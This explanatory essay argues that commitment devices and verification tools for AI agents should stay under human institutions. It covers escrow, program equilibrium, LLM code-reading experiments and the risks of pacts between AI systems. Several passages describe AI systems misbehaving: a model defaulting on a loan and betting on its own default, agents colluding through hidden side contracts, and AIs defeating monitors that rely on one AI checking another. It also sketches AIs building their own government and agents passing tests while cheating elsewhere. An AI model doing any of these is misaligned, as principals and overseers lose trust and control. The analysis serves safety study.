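# Keeping commitment devices and verification tools under human rather than AI control

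## What are commitment devices and verification tools, and what would it mean for people to hold them?

A commitment device makes a promise impossible to break or leaves whoever breaks it worse off. Examples include escrow, contracts that a court will enforce, and smart contracts, which are programs on a shared public ledger that pay out money when their conditions are met. A verification tool is a way to check what an agent, program or chip is, does or will do. The two usually work together, since people can't punish a breach they can't detect. A promise is a credible commitment when a device or check gives others good reason to believe it will be kept.

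Merchants, banks and states have relied on commitment devices and verification tools for centuries. AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, now have a use for them too. An agent acts for a person or organisation, its principal, and agents with different principals need some way to rely on each other's word. But a device that binds two agents to a useful trade could also bind two AI systems to a pact that excludes people. One proposal is to let agents use these devices and tools while human institutions, such as courts, banks and regulators, keep control of them.

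### Why a bare promise is not enough

Game theorists illustrate the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose two firms have promised to send each other a batch of spare parts. Sending a batch costs a firm 1, and receiving one is worth 3 to it. The firms choose simultaneously, and the game is "one-shot", meaning they will never deal with each other again. Each cell of the table gives the first firm's payoff, then the second's.

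| | Second firm sends (cooperates) | Second firm sends nothing (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| First firm sends (cooperates) | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First firm sends nothing (defects) | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second firm sends its parts, the first firm gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second firm sends nothing, the first gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way it gains 1 by defecting, and the second firm faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Their promises made no difference because a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs.

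An escrow agent changes the payoffs. Each firm ships its batch to the agent, who exchanges the batches if both arrive. If only one arrives, the agent returns it at no cost. A firm can no longer receive a batch without shipping one, so the payoffs of 3 and −1 disappear. Shipping now yields 2 if the other firm ships and 0 if it does not, while holding back always yields 0. The agent can charge each firm any fee below 2 and still leave both better off than they would be without the trade.

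A penalty makes cheating expensive but still possible. If a court imposes a fine *f* on any firm that defects, defecting yields 3 − *f* against a firm that sends and −*f* against one that does not, so cooperating is better in both cases once *f* is greater than 1. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for rationality and AI, gives the general rule that a party has committed itself when the penalty outweighs any benefit from defecting.

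Verification matters because courts miss some breaches. If the court catches a cheat with probability *p*, the expected fine is only *pf*, so *f* has to exceed 1/*p*. If it catches one breach in four, for example, the fine must be above 4. Courts also fine some honest firms by mistake. If this happens with probability *q*, cooperation pays only when (*p* − *q*)*f* is greater than 1, which no fine can achieve if *p* equals *q*. Suppose the court catches half of all cheats and wrongly fines a quarter of honest firms. A fine of 5 is then enough to keep both firms honest, but each honest firm expects to lose 1.25 to mistaken fines, more than half of what it gains from the trade.

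Committing first is risky, because a firm that binds itself alone has to send its parts, while the other firm can keep its own and collect 3. LessWrong's entry on commitment mechanisms describes a remedy, the assurance contract, in which each party's commitment depends on the others committing.

AI Digest reports, in its profile of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, that the model was given the goal of maximising its play money on the prediction market Manifold. It began with 500 units and accepted a loan of 5,000. It then refused to repay, and in a market on whether it would repay, it bet that it would not. This bet was the reverse of a commitment device because it added a reward for default. If the model had bet the same money on repayment, its lender would have had some reason to expect the loan back.

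Commitment also strengthens threats. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel has made a credible commitment, and the other driver has to swerve or crash. Whoever runs a commitment device therefore has to decide which commitments it should back.

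### Checking before the act and after it

Suppose a teenager promises not to play a video game during exam week, and the family locks the console in a safe with a timer. The parent inspects the lock and the timer before the week begins. This is verification before the act (*ex ante*), and it leaves the teenager little chance to break the promise. The parent could instead install an app that sends an alert whenever someone starts the console. This is verification after the act (*ex post*), and it helps only if the parent can still do something about the breach. Escrow is similar to the safe, and a fine is similar to the app, except that a large enough fine also deters people from breaking the promise.

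By inspecting the safe, the parent learns that the door locks and the timer works, which is a reason to trust the mechanism. But the teenager could still play at a friend's house. Whether a closed safe shows that the teenager kept the promise depends on the setting, which is everything outside the mechanism that gives its result a meaning. Engineers can test a mechanism very thoroughly, but trust in the setting rests on institutions, common sense and knowing the people involved, and is rarely as firm.

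Financial software has failed in this way. The digital coin TerraUSD was supposed to stay at one dollar because holders could always swap it for a dollar's worth of a sister coin, Luna. In May 2022 holders lost faith in both coins, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared within a week. A perfect check of the swap program would not have helped, because the design depended on people continuing to want Luna. Verifying AI agents has a similar limit. A chip can produce an accurate signed record of which program it is running, but that record does not show whether a second copy of the agent is running on another machine.

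An AI system that is itself a party to a deal may have almost no independent way to check that a promise is real. *Making Credible Deals With AI* (Potham, 2026) considers a lab that wants to trade with a scheming AI, meaning one that hides its own goals. The lab might offer to donate to causes that further the AI's goals if the AI reveals its misalignment. But the AI knows that the lab controls its training data, tool outputs and context, and so could fabricate a signed contract. Total control over what an AI sees helps the lab check the AI, but it also makes the lab's promises harder for the AI to believe. This is a smaller problem when the AI is only an agent for someone else, because then mainly the principals have to believe the promise.

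### The five powers

A commitment device or verification tool is human-held when human institutions decide who may use it, which terms it accepts, who sees the evidence, who enforces the agreement and who may override the outcome.

A bank escrow involves all five powers. Suppose a buyer puts $20,000 into an escrow account for a used machine, and the bank must pay the seller once the machine passes inspection. The bank checks the identity of both parties and may turn either away. It reads the agreement and refuses conditions that it cannot judge or that the law forbids. The inspector's report goes to the bank, and a court can demand to see it. The bank then moves the money. If the seller turns out to have forged the report, a judge can freeze the account or order repayment. Several institutions share these powers, which gives some protection because a judge can still act against a dishonest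 bank. The bank's computers make the transfer, but it remains under human control because the bank can stop or reprogram them.

The same escrow could also run as a smart contract with no operator. Anyone with a cryptographic key can use it, and the program cannot detect whether a person, a company or an AI agent controls the key. The parties write the terms, and nobody reviews them. Everyone can see the payments on the public ledger, but the program cannot inspect a machine, so someone has to supply the inspection result. Whoever does so holds much of the power over evidence. The computers that maintain the ledger carry out the payment automatically, and nobody can reverse it unless the contract includes a way to do so.

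People have sometimes found an override anyway. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum ledger, and drained about $50 million. Most of the people running Ethereum's software then adopted a changed version of the ledger that gave investors their money back. That rescue was improvised, and it took a very large loss to prompt it. People would be unlikely to make the same effort over a contract worth a few hundred dollars between two AI agents, even if the contract did real harm to someone else.

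An institution that holds only some of the powers may control very little. If it can override an agreement but never sees the evidence, it will not know when to do so. If it licenses the users but ignores the terms of their agreements, those users can still promise each other anything.

Existing proposals for AI agents tend to treat commitment devices and tools for human intervention separately. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes nine kinds of technical system, all external to the agents, that would shape how agents deal with the world. These include commitment devices, oversight layers that let a person intervene in an agent's actions, and rollbacks that void or undo those actions. The paper proposes commitment devices for cooperation problems between agents, and oversight layers and rollbacks for misuse and for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues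 aims that its developers did not intend. It leaves open when someone should undo a decision. A human-held commitment device combines these functions, so its designers have to settle that question, knowing that any power to undo an agreement gives the parties reason to doubt that it will stand.

### Whose promise the device enforces

In the simplest arrangement, people use AI to bind themselves to an agreement. Two governments, for example, might sign an agreement and have AI systems monitor it or carry it out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that such agreements could matter soon because some deals benefit both sides only while they share uncertainty about the future. Two states that each fear losing a race for advanced AI might agree to share the proceeds. Once one of them has won, it has a strong incentive to walk away, so the deal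 is worth little without a commitment device that still binds the winner.

AI agents can also make binding promises on behalf of principals. Chan and colleagues imagine a company whose agents do most of the work and commit to carrying out tasks, much as companies sign contracts. Agents are not legal entities, so a person or a corporation has to answer for the promise. A link between an agent and a legal identity, which they call identity binding, could be evidence that the agent entered a contract for a particular principal.

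AI systems could also bind themselves for their own ends. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent cooperation failures between powerful AIs, suggests that such systems might deploy subagents bound to auditable instructions. Two systems could then each commit to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same commitment. This idea comes from the study of program equilibrium, in which programs read each other's code before they act. The organisation also warns that the same ability could lock several parties into incompatible demands.

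It is uncertain how good AI systems will be at this. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, expects transformative AI systems to be better at commitment than people are. Leskelä is more doubtful about early systems, because large neural networks may stay as opaque to each other as human brains are, and independently trained systems lack the shared evolutionary history that helps people judge one another. Early systems could be worse than humans at being believed until they redesign themselves to be more transparent. This disagreement matters because systems that are opaque to each other need an outside device, which people can withhold.

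A smart contract treats the same deposits and conditions identically in all three arrangements. For example, two purchasing agents might sign a delivery agreement for their principals and add a clause that they will never bid against each other. The clause is a side contract, an agreement hidden from the agents' principals, but it looks like ordinary business. To catch it, an institution has to read the terms and work out whose interests they serve. Checking that both agents have registered owners would not be enough.

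### The central question

The question is whether human-held devices can preserve useful cooperation between agents while preventing AI systems from making enforceable agreements with each other for their own ends. A design can fail in two ways. The burden of the controls may outweigh the benefit of cooperation, as when an escrow fee uses up the whole gain from a trade. Or AI systems may find other ways to bind each other, in which case human control of the device would prevent little.

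This design idea draws on several literatures and appears to have no single founding text. Game theory explains what enforcement and mutual inspection can achieve. Computer security provides ways to check programs and chips, and law provides institutions that already judge and enforce contracts. Research on AI agents proposes ways to connect these methods and institutions to software that acts on its own.

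Leskelä proposes a central arbitrator, an AI system with far more computing power than the parties, to judge whether they intend to keep their commitments. It would verify promises but not punish anyone for breaking them. People in AI labs or safety organisations could set it up, but so could AI systems acting together, or a single unusually credible agent with its own goals. The arbitrator might cost more than the bargains it makes possible are worth. It also might not work, because greater computing power may not be enough to judge another system's intentions. Researchers have vastly more neurons than a nematode worm, yet they still cannot explain most of what its 302 neurons do.

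Even if people build an arbitrator, they would not automatically hold it. In Leskelä's sketch, the arbitrator has to stay well ahead of every agent it judges, and it could grow by collecting resources from the agents that benefit from it. Its builders might begin with all five powers and find years later that they can no longer follow its evidence, or that they depend on it too much to switch it off.

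## How can AI systems bind themselves to each other by reading each other's code?

Unlike a person, a software agent can show its counterpart the instructions that will make its decision. If each agent's instructions depend on what the other's instructions will do, the two can exchange conditional promises without a court or an escrow agent. Researchers have studied versions of this idea since the 1980s, and it took its present form in Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

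In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. The program receives the text of the other players' programs and outputs an action. This is possible because a program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

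### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In the spare-parts game, sending a batch costs a firm 1 and receiving one is worth 3. Suppose each firm writes a program to make the decision and hands it to a computer that runs both. Tennenholtz's program, which later researchers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both firms submit this program, the texts match, both firms send their parts, and each gets 2. If the first firm submits anything else, such as a program that never sends, the texts differ, so the second firm's program holds back and the first firm gets at most 0. The payoffs are the same as before, but a firm can no longer defect while the other cooperates. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is stable even though the firms meet only once and nobody fines a firm for cheating.

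This only works if the submission is final. If the first firm could swap its program after the comparison, the second firm would again be relying on only a promise. The computer is therefore part of the commitment device, because it shows each program the true text of the other and runs the same programs it accepted.

CliqueBot is also very fragile. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, two groups that write slightly different versions will defect against each other, even though both versions express the same policy. The players must agree on the exact text beforehand, which is difficult for agents that have never dealt with each other.

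### A program that looks for a proof

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", depends much less on the exact wording of its opponent's code. It searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and if not, it defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses the program in detail.

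If the opponent always cooperates, there is a simple proof that it will, and DupocBot finds it as long as *k* is large enough. If the opponent always defects, the search fails because a sound proof system cannot prove the false statement that the opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, since it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. The opponent's programming language and small differences in its code don't matter.

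When DupocBot meets its own copy, both cooperate once *k* is large enough. Each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove that the first will, and so on. One might therefore expect both searches to run out and both copies to defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, around 95% predicted defection after roughly five minutes of discussion.

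The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove the conditional "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "the two copies will cooperate". The conditional follows from DupocBot's code, because if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, each copy will find it and cooperate. So by Löb's theorem, the proof exists.

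The theorem's proof avoids the endless regress by starting from a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct this sentence, Ψ: "If Ψ has a proof, the copies will cooperate."

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one.
2. Combining this fact with Ψ itself yields a proof that the copies will cooperate.
3. The copies are searching for exactly such a proof, so they find it and cooperate.
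4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if Ψ has a proof, the copies will cooperate. But that is just what Ψ states, so these steps are a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, the copies cooperate.

The argument uses only the fact that each copy cooperates once it has a proof, so neither copy has to model the other modeling it. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which is why the result needs a large *k*.

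Self-fulfilling proofs can also produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. It seems more generous than DupocBot, yet two copies of CupodBot defect against each other by the same reasoning. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when the two programs meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

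DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to verify, even if that opponent would have cooperated, so a population with many DupocBots would put pressure on other programs to become easier to verify. But a person may not be able to follow code that another AI system can verify.

### Which agreements programs can support

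Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of a general result, the folk theorem for program games. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies produces them, where each player may randomise independently. They are individually rational if every player gets at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best response. In the spare-parts game this value is 0, because the worst one firm can do to the other is send nothing, and the other's best reply is to send nothing back.

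The proof generalises CliqueBot. Every player submits the same program, which lists each player's agreed strategy and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. A player who deviates gets at most its minimax value, so it can't gain.

The theorem covers lopsided agreements as well as fair ones. If the first firm always sends and the second sends half the time, their average payoffs are 0.5 and 2.5. Both are above 0, so some pair of programs makes this deal stable too. The theorem doesn't determine which deal the players will reach, and programs written for different deals may punish each other.

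It also counts only the payoffs of those who submit programs. Two purchasing agents could face a Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to bid against each other, and a pact never to do so would be just as stable as the exchange of spare parts. The seller would lose money, but that loss would not count because the seller has no program in the game.

The mathematics is the same whether a person or an AI system chose the program. Tennenholtz uses "player" and "programmer" interchangeably. Critch and colleagues apply the theory to human institutions that open their rules and procedures to each other. Cooper and colleagues mention both principals who design agents and agents that deal with each other directly. When two companies choose the programs, they have something much like an ordinary contract, but when two AI systems choose the same programs for their own ends, they have a binding pact with each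 other. Control over courts and escrow accounts would not prevent that pact, because the programs carry out the punishment themselves.

Programs can also support these agreements by simulating each other instead of searching for proofs. Cooper and colleagues study this approach because it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. The simplest such program, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it, and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two copies meet, one simulation can start another, but at each level there is a chance *ε* that the program cooperates outright. This ends the chain, and every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. With *ε* at 0.05, the chain averages 19 simulations. With the spare-parts payoffs, a firm that always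 defects against this program gets 3*ε* on average, so it does better by cooperating as long as *ε* is below 2/3.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the chain branches and the simulations may multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how many levels deep to simulate. They prove that simulation can then support nearly every agreement covered by the folk theorem, and that some agreements can't be reached without the shared stream. An institution that supplied the random numbers could therefore block some pacts by withholding them, but not simple cooperation between two programs, which doesn't need them.

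### Visibility as something a designer can set

In all these results, the programs can read each other's full code. Real agents usually have much less information about each other. One agent may be able to query another without access to its weights (the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour), or may only have information about which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues treat how much agents can see of each other as something a designer can control.

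In this model, a program receives a belief about its opponent's program rather than the program's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted, and a "transparency map" determines which belief each possible opponent produces. If the belief always puts probability 1 on the true program, the model reduces to Tennenholtz's. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

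The paper's main theorem about visibility applies when both players can deviate undetectably, meaning that each can always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Program equilibria then produce exactly the outcomes of the ordinary game, provided each player submits a single program instead of picking one at random. In the spare-parts game, that outcome is mutual defection.

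To see why, suppose both firms' programs send. The first firm could substitute a look-alike that sends nothing. The second firm's program would receive the same belief as before and still send, so the first firm would get 3 instead of 2, which means the cooperative pair was not an equilibrium. In this game, cooperation fails even if only one firm can deviate undetected, because that firm will defect and the other then has no reason to send its parts.

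A signal helps agents form a pact only if it reveals how the opponent will act. Two agents that learn each other's maker, size and programming language may still be unable to form one. Tests are also a weak basis for a pact if the agent being tested can recognise them, because it can behave well on the tests and do as it likes on other inputs.

### How much visibility is enough

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes between the two extremes, using the same payoffs as the spare-parts game and a library of eight programs.

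| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
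| DupocBot | If it proves that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it proves that the opponent will defect against it |

With full visibility, the probability that both players cooperate is 1, 11/18 or 0, depending on the equilibrium. DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In simulations where programs with above-average payoffs become more common, all 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mix, ended in full cooperation.

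They then made the programs less transparent to each other. Their transparency scale runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight programs takes 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. They compared a behavioural signal, which tends to mix up programs that take similar actions, with a syntactic signal, which tends to mix up programs with similar code. Each program also had a caution level, the minimum probability it must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

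With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The other caution levels had similarly sharp thresholds.

| Caution | Threshold, behavioural signal | Threshold, syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
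| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs that require certainty need full transparency, but at a caution of 0.5, a syntactic signal of about a fifth of a bit is enough. A designer who wants to prevent pacts by limiting what agents can see may therefore not know the safe limit, because it depends on how cautious the agents are.

Below the transparency thresholds, populations normally settled on mutual defection. With behavioural signals, though, the mix of programs kept cycling instead of settling in three narrow ranges of transparency: 0.03 for a caution of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 for a caution of 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 for a caution of 0.9. In these ranges, mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time.

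The thresholds also depend on an unproved convention about the length of certain proofs. DBot cooperates with any program that defects against DefectBot, including DupocBot. But to prove this in advance, DupocBot has to prove that its own search against DefectBot will fail, and that proof may exceed DupocBot's length limit. Whether it does depends on an open problem in logic. The same difficulty affects DupocBot's game against EBot.

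Duclaux and colleagues first assumed that the proofs do not fit, so that DupocBot defects in both games, and then repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption. With full visibility, little changed, and 959 of 1,000 populations still reached full cooperation. With partial visibility, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appeared in some ranges of low transparency.

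### What happens when language models write the programs

People wrote or designed the programs in most of this research. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs.

For the reading test, the researchers gave models the code of 239 existing strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one at a time, and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the researchers removed the comments and replaced all function and variable names with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are better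 treated as a lower bound on what AI systems can do.

Agents can cooperate without reading each other's code perfectly. Suppose one firm's agent sends parts only if it judges that the other firm's program will send, and its judgement is right with probability *a*. The other firm then gets 3*a* − 1 on average from a program that sends and 3(1 − *a*) from a program that does not. Sending gives the higher average when *a* is above 2/3, and o4-mini's score is well above that. But this score is weak evidence of how accurately it would judge code from an agent that wants to cheat and so has a reason to disguise its code, because the 239 strategies were written by people who had no such reason.

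For the writing test, pairs of agents running on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and at each stage the programs played a ten-round game. Before writing its next program, an agent could read the one its opponent had just used. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The game was either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. In the Coin Game, a player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent takes a coin of that colour.

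Agents of every type generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The deceptive and purely self-interested agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints often, meaning code that seems mainly designed to mislead. Another language model, GPT-4o, assigned these labels.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model which types would spread in a large population. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested type took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

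The experiment is better evidence that models can write such programs than that the programs bind them. The agents' code inspected the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat works because the players meet again, and it doesn't require reading code. A one-off deal between strangers would be a harder test, because the two sides would have no future dealings to give them a reason to keep their promises.

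### From short programs to neural networks

DupocBot is a few lines long, but a modern AI agent depends on a neural network with billions of parameters. No known method lets one network read another's parameters and prove what the other will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this a "representational bottleneck". Feeding one network's parameters into another would take a huge amount of computation, and the parameters have no clear meaning to the receiving network.

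One solution is to have a language model write the agent's policy as ordinary source code, which another language model can read. The model revises its code in response to the opponent's code, using game scores and software tests as feedback. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid. Players gain by working together in these tasks, so the results do not show whether code can hold an agent to a promise it would prefer to break.

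A submitted program also binds an agent only on the decision that the agent delegates to it. A purchasing agent could submit an honest program for a delivery contract and then cheat on the next contract, or leak the other side's prices by email. To bind the agent as a whole, its counterpart would need to understand the network that writes the programs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the program could also be a prompt, which a language model interprets. The prompt is easy to read, but the model's response to it still depends on its weights.

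Proof takes a lot of work even for toy programs. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do rather than run DupocBot's search, because going through every possible proof is impractical. They checked the results with the proof assistant Lean. The formal version covers twelve programs and runs to about 159,000 lines, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. Much of that effort went into general theory that later work can reuse. Smarter search could also help a great deal. Critch and colleagues observe that if the first candidate on DupocBot's list happened to be the right proof, both copies would finish in a fraction of a second.

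The approach also doesn't require certainty about the opponent's action. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. When two copies meet, they both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 if *q* is 0.95. This version suits neural networks better because their outputs often involve chance, but someone still has to prove the bound.

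Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, to help narrow the gap. If it succeeds, tools that people build to understand AI systems could also help those systems rely on each other. Copies of the same model may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code, just because they are similar.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

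Even if an AI system can read another system's code perfectly, it can't tell from the code alone whether that code controls the other system's actions. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict gives the example of two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each robot can read the other's program, and both programs output "cooperate". But unless someone verifies that a program's output controls the robot's arm, the robot could still press the button for "defect".

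An agent could also share one program and run another. Its counterpart might run the shared program in a sealed test environment and compare the results with the agent's actual behavior. This would expose a careless fake, but it would not catch an agent whose real program behaves like the shared one until it can gain by cheating. The shared program might also be genuine when inspected but out of date by the time of the deal.

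The true-copy problem is a case of undetectable deviation. If an agent can display any file while running something else, its counterpart can read the whole file without seeing any of the program that is running. By the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues, exchanging code then adds nothing to the ordinary game.

Imperfect checks can still help. Suppose a fake gets past inspection with probability *s*, while an honest file always passes. In the spare-parts game, a firm that uses a fake to cheat gets 3*s* on average, and an honest firm gets 2, so honesty is the better choice as long as *s* is below 2/3. The check must be more reliable when cheating is more rewarding. If undetected cheating earned 20 instead of 3, *s* would have to be below 0.1.

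One possible answer is remote attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the program it is running. To rule out a second program on another machine, a counterpart could also demand that the agent solve hard puzzles throughout the deal, leaving it no computing power for anything else. But the counterpart would have to know how much hardware the agent has, and an agent with a faster way to solve the puzzles would still have some computing power left over.

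Tennenholtz's players avoid most of these difficulties because one shared computer receives and runs both programs. Whoever operates that computer can refuse a program or stop it before it acts. Similarly, if an agent runs on rented servers, the company that owns them controls what runs there, so the agent would probably need the company's help to prove to anyone else which program it is.

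## What would people gain and lose by denying AI systems binding pacts?

Whoever runs the computer on which two AI systems interact can deny them the means to make binding agreements. This would stop some harmful agreements but also useful ones, including some that might prevent a fight.

### Who is left outside the agreement

Chan and colleagues describe two uses of commitment devices that could benefit nearly everyone. Agents could pool money for projects that none of them would fund alone, as people do on Kickstarter, where backers pay only if enough people pledge. They could also agree to avoid a risky activity as long as others avoid it too. For example, agents that run AI companies could promise not to build systems above some level of capability without adequate safeguards. But better cooperation between agents could also harm people outside the coalition, such as those less able to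 use the same technology.

The people outside a pact between AI systems may include those who are supposed to be in charge. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that many plans for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. In some of these plans, people use one AI system to check another's work because they can't check it themselves. If the two systems can make a pact, the check stops working, possibly without anyone noticing.

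Small pacts could also grow into larger ones. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how AI systems might build a government of their own. They might begin with strikes at companies that employ them, then pool resources for research, adopt voting procedures, set up police forces for mutual protection, and eventually tax each other by threat of force. Most of these steps require members to keep contributing when they would rather not. Without enforceable pacts, these steps would be harder to complete, though not impossible.

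The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its introductory course, treats the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, a term from Cold War export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. Commitment solves cooperation problems, but it also makes threats believable. The course's other examples are understanding what others believe and want, which helps an agent cooperate with them but also lets it manipulate them, and punishment, which upholds social norms but is also a tool of coercion.

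The course's response is differential technology development, which means trying to develop protective technologies early and delaying those that add risk. Its example is the timing of seat belts relative to fast cars. Human-held commitment devices fit this approach if people can build them before AI systems have their own. But the course notes that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion, so a person or institution has to judge who is affected.

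### Threats and races to commit

Making a promise binding can help an extortionist, even when the promise is only to restore the victim's property. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Suppose the files are worth 100 to the victim, who thinks there is a 30% chance that the hacker will restore them after payment, so paying is worth at most 30. If an escrow program guarantees that payment releases the key, the victim would pay up to 100, and the hacker can demand more than three times as much.

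Hammond and colleagues also discuss the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. Automation made the threat credible but left little chance to stop a mistaken launch. Giving a person the power to intervene does not always help. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it.

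Some threats are credible only because nobody can intervene. Anyone who wants to make such a threat has a reason to hand the decision to an AI system.

Parties may also rush to commit before others do, which researchers call a commitment race. Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 units of a resource. If neither commits in advance, they split it evenly. If only one binds itself beforehand to accept no less than 70, the other does best to take the remaining 30. But if both do this, their demands add up to 140 and both get nothing.

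Let *x* be the probability that the other system binds itself. Binding yields 70(1 − *x*) on average, and waiting yields 50(1 − *x*) + 30*x*, so binding is better whenever *x* is below 0.4. If both systems follow the same policy, the stable outcome is that each binds itself 40% of the time. Both then bind themselves, and get nothing, 16% of the time.

A ban on pacts would not prevent extortion, because a system doesn't need a partner to bind itself to a demand or a threat. The ban might also remove a remedy, since two systems could otherwise agree not to bind themselves before they negotiate. People who want to prevent extortion therefore have to restrict one-sided commitments as well as agreements.

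Hammond and colleagues suggest building some trust without commitment devices, for example by giving agents permanent identifiers so that they can acquire reputations. An agent could also gain a reputation for carrying out threats. But it would have to accept any losses from doing so and avoid punishment afterwards, so reputation probably favours cooperation more than a commitment device does.

### Why side contracts make supervision expensive

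Economists have for decades studied a smaller version of this problem, in which a supervisor makes a secret deal with the person being supervised. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) uses the example of a factory. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the pieces arrive.

If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, honest reports cost almost nothing. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and ties the worker's pay to the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain when the engineer underreports faults. In Tirole's example, the engineer becomes useless to the owner. Tirole notes that this extreme result depends on the owner having no other evidence of quality. An owner who hears customers' complaints,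 for instance, can tie the engineer's pay to them.

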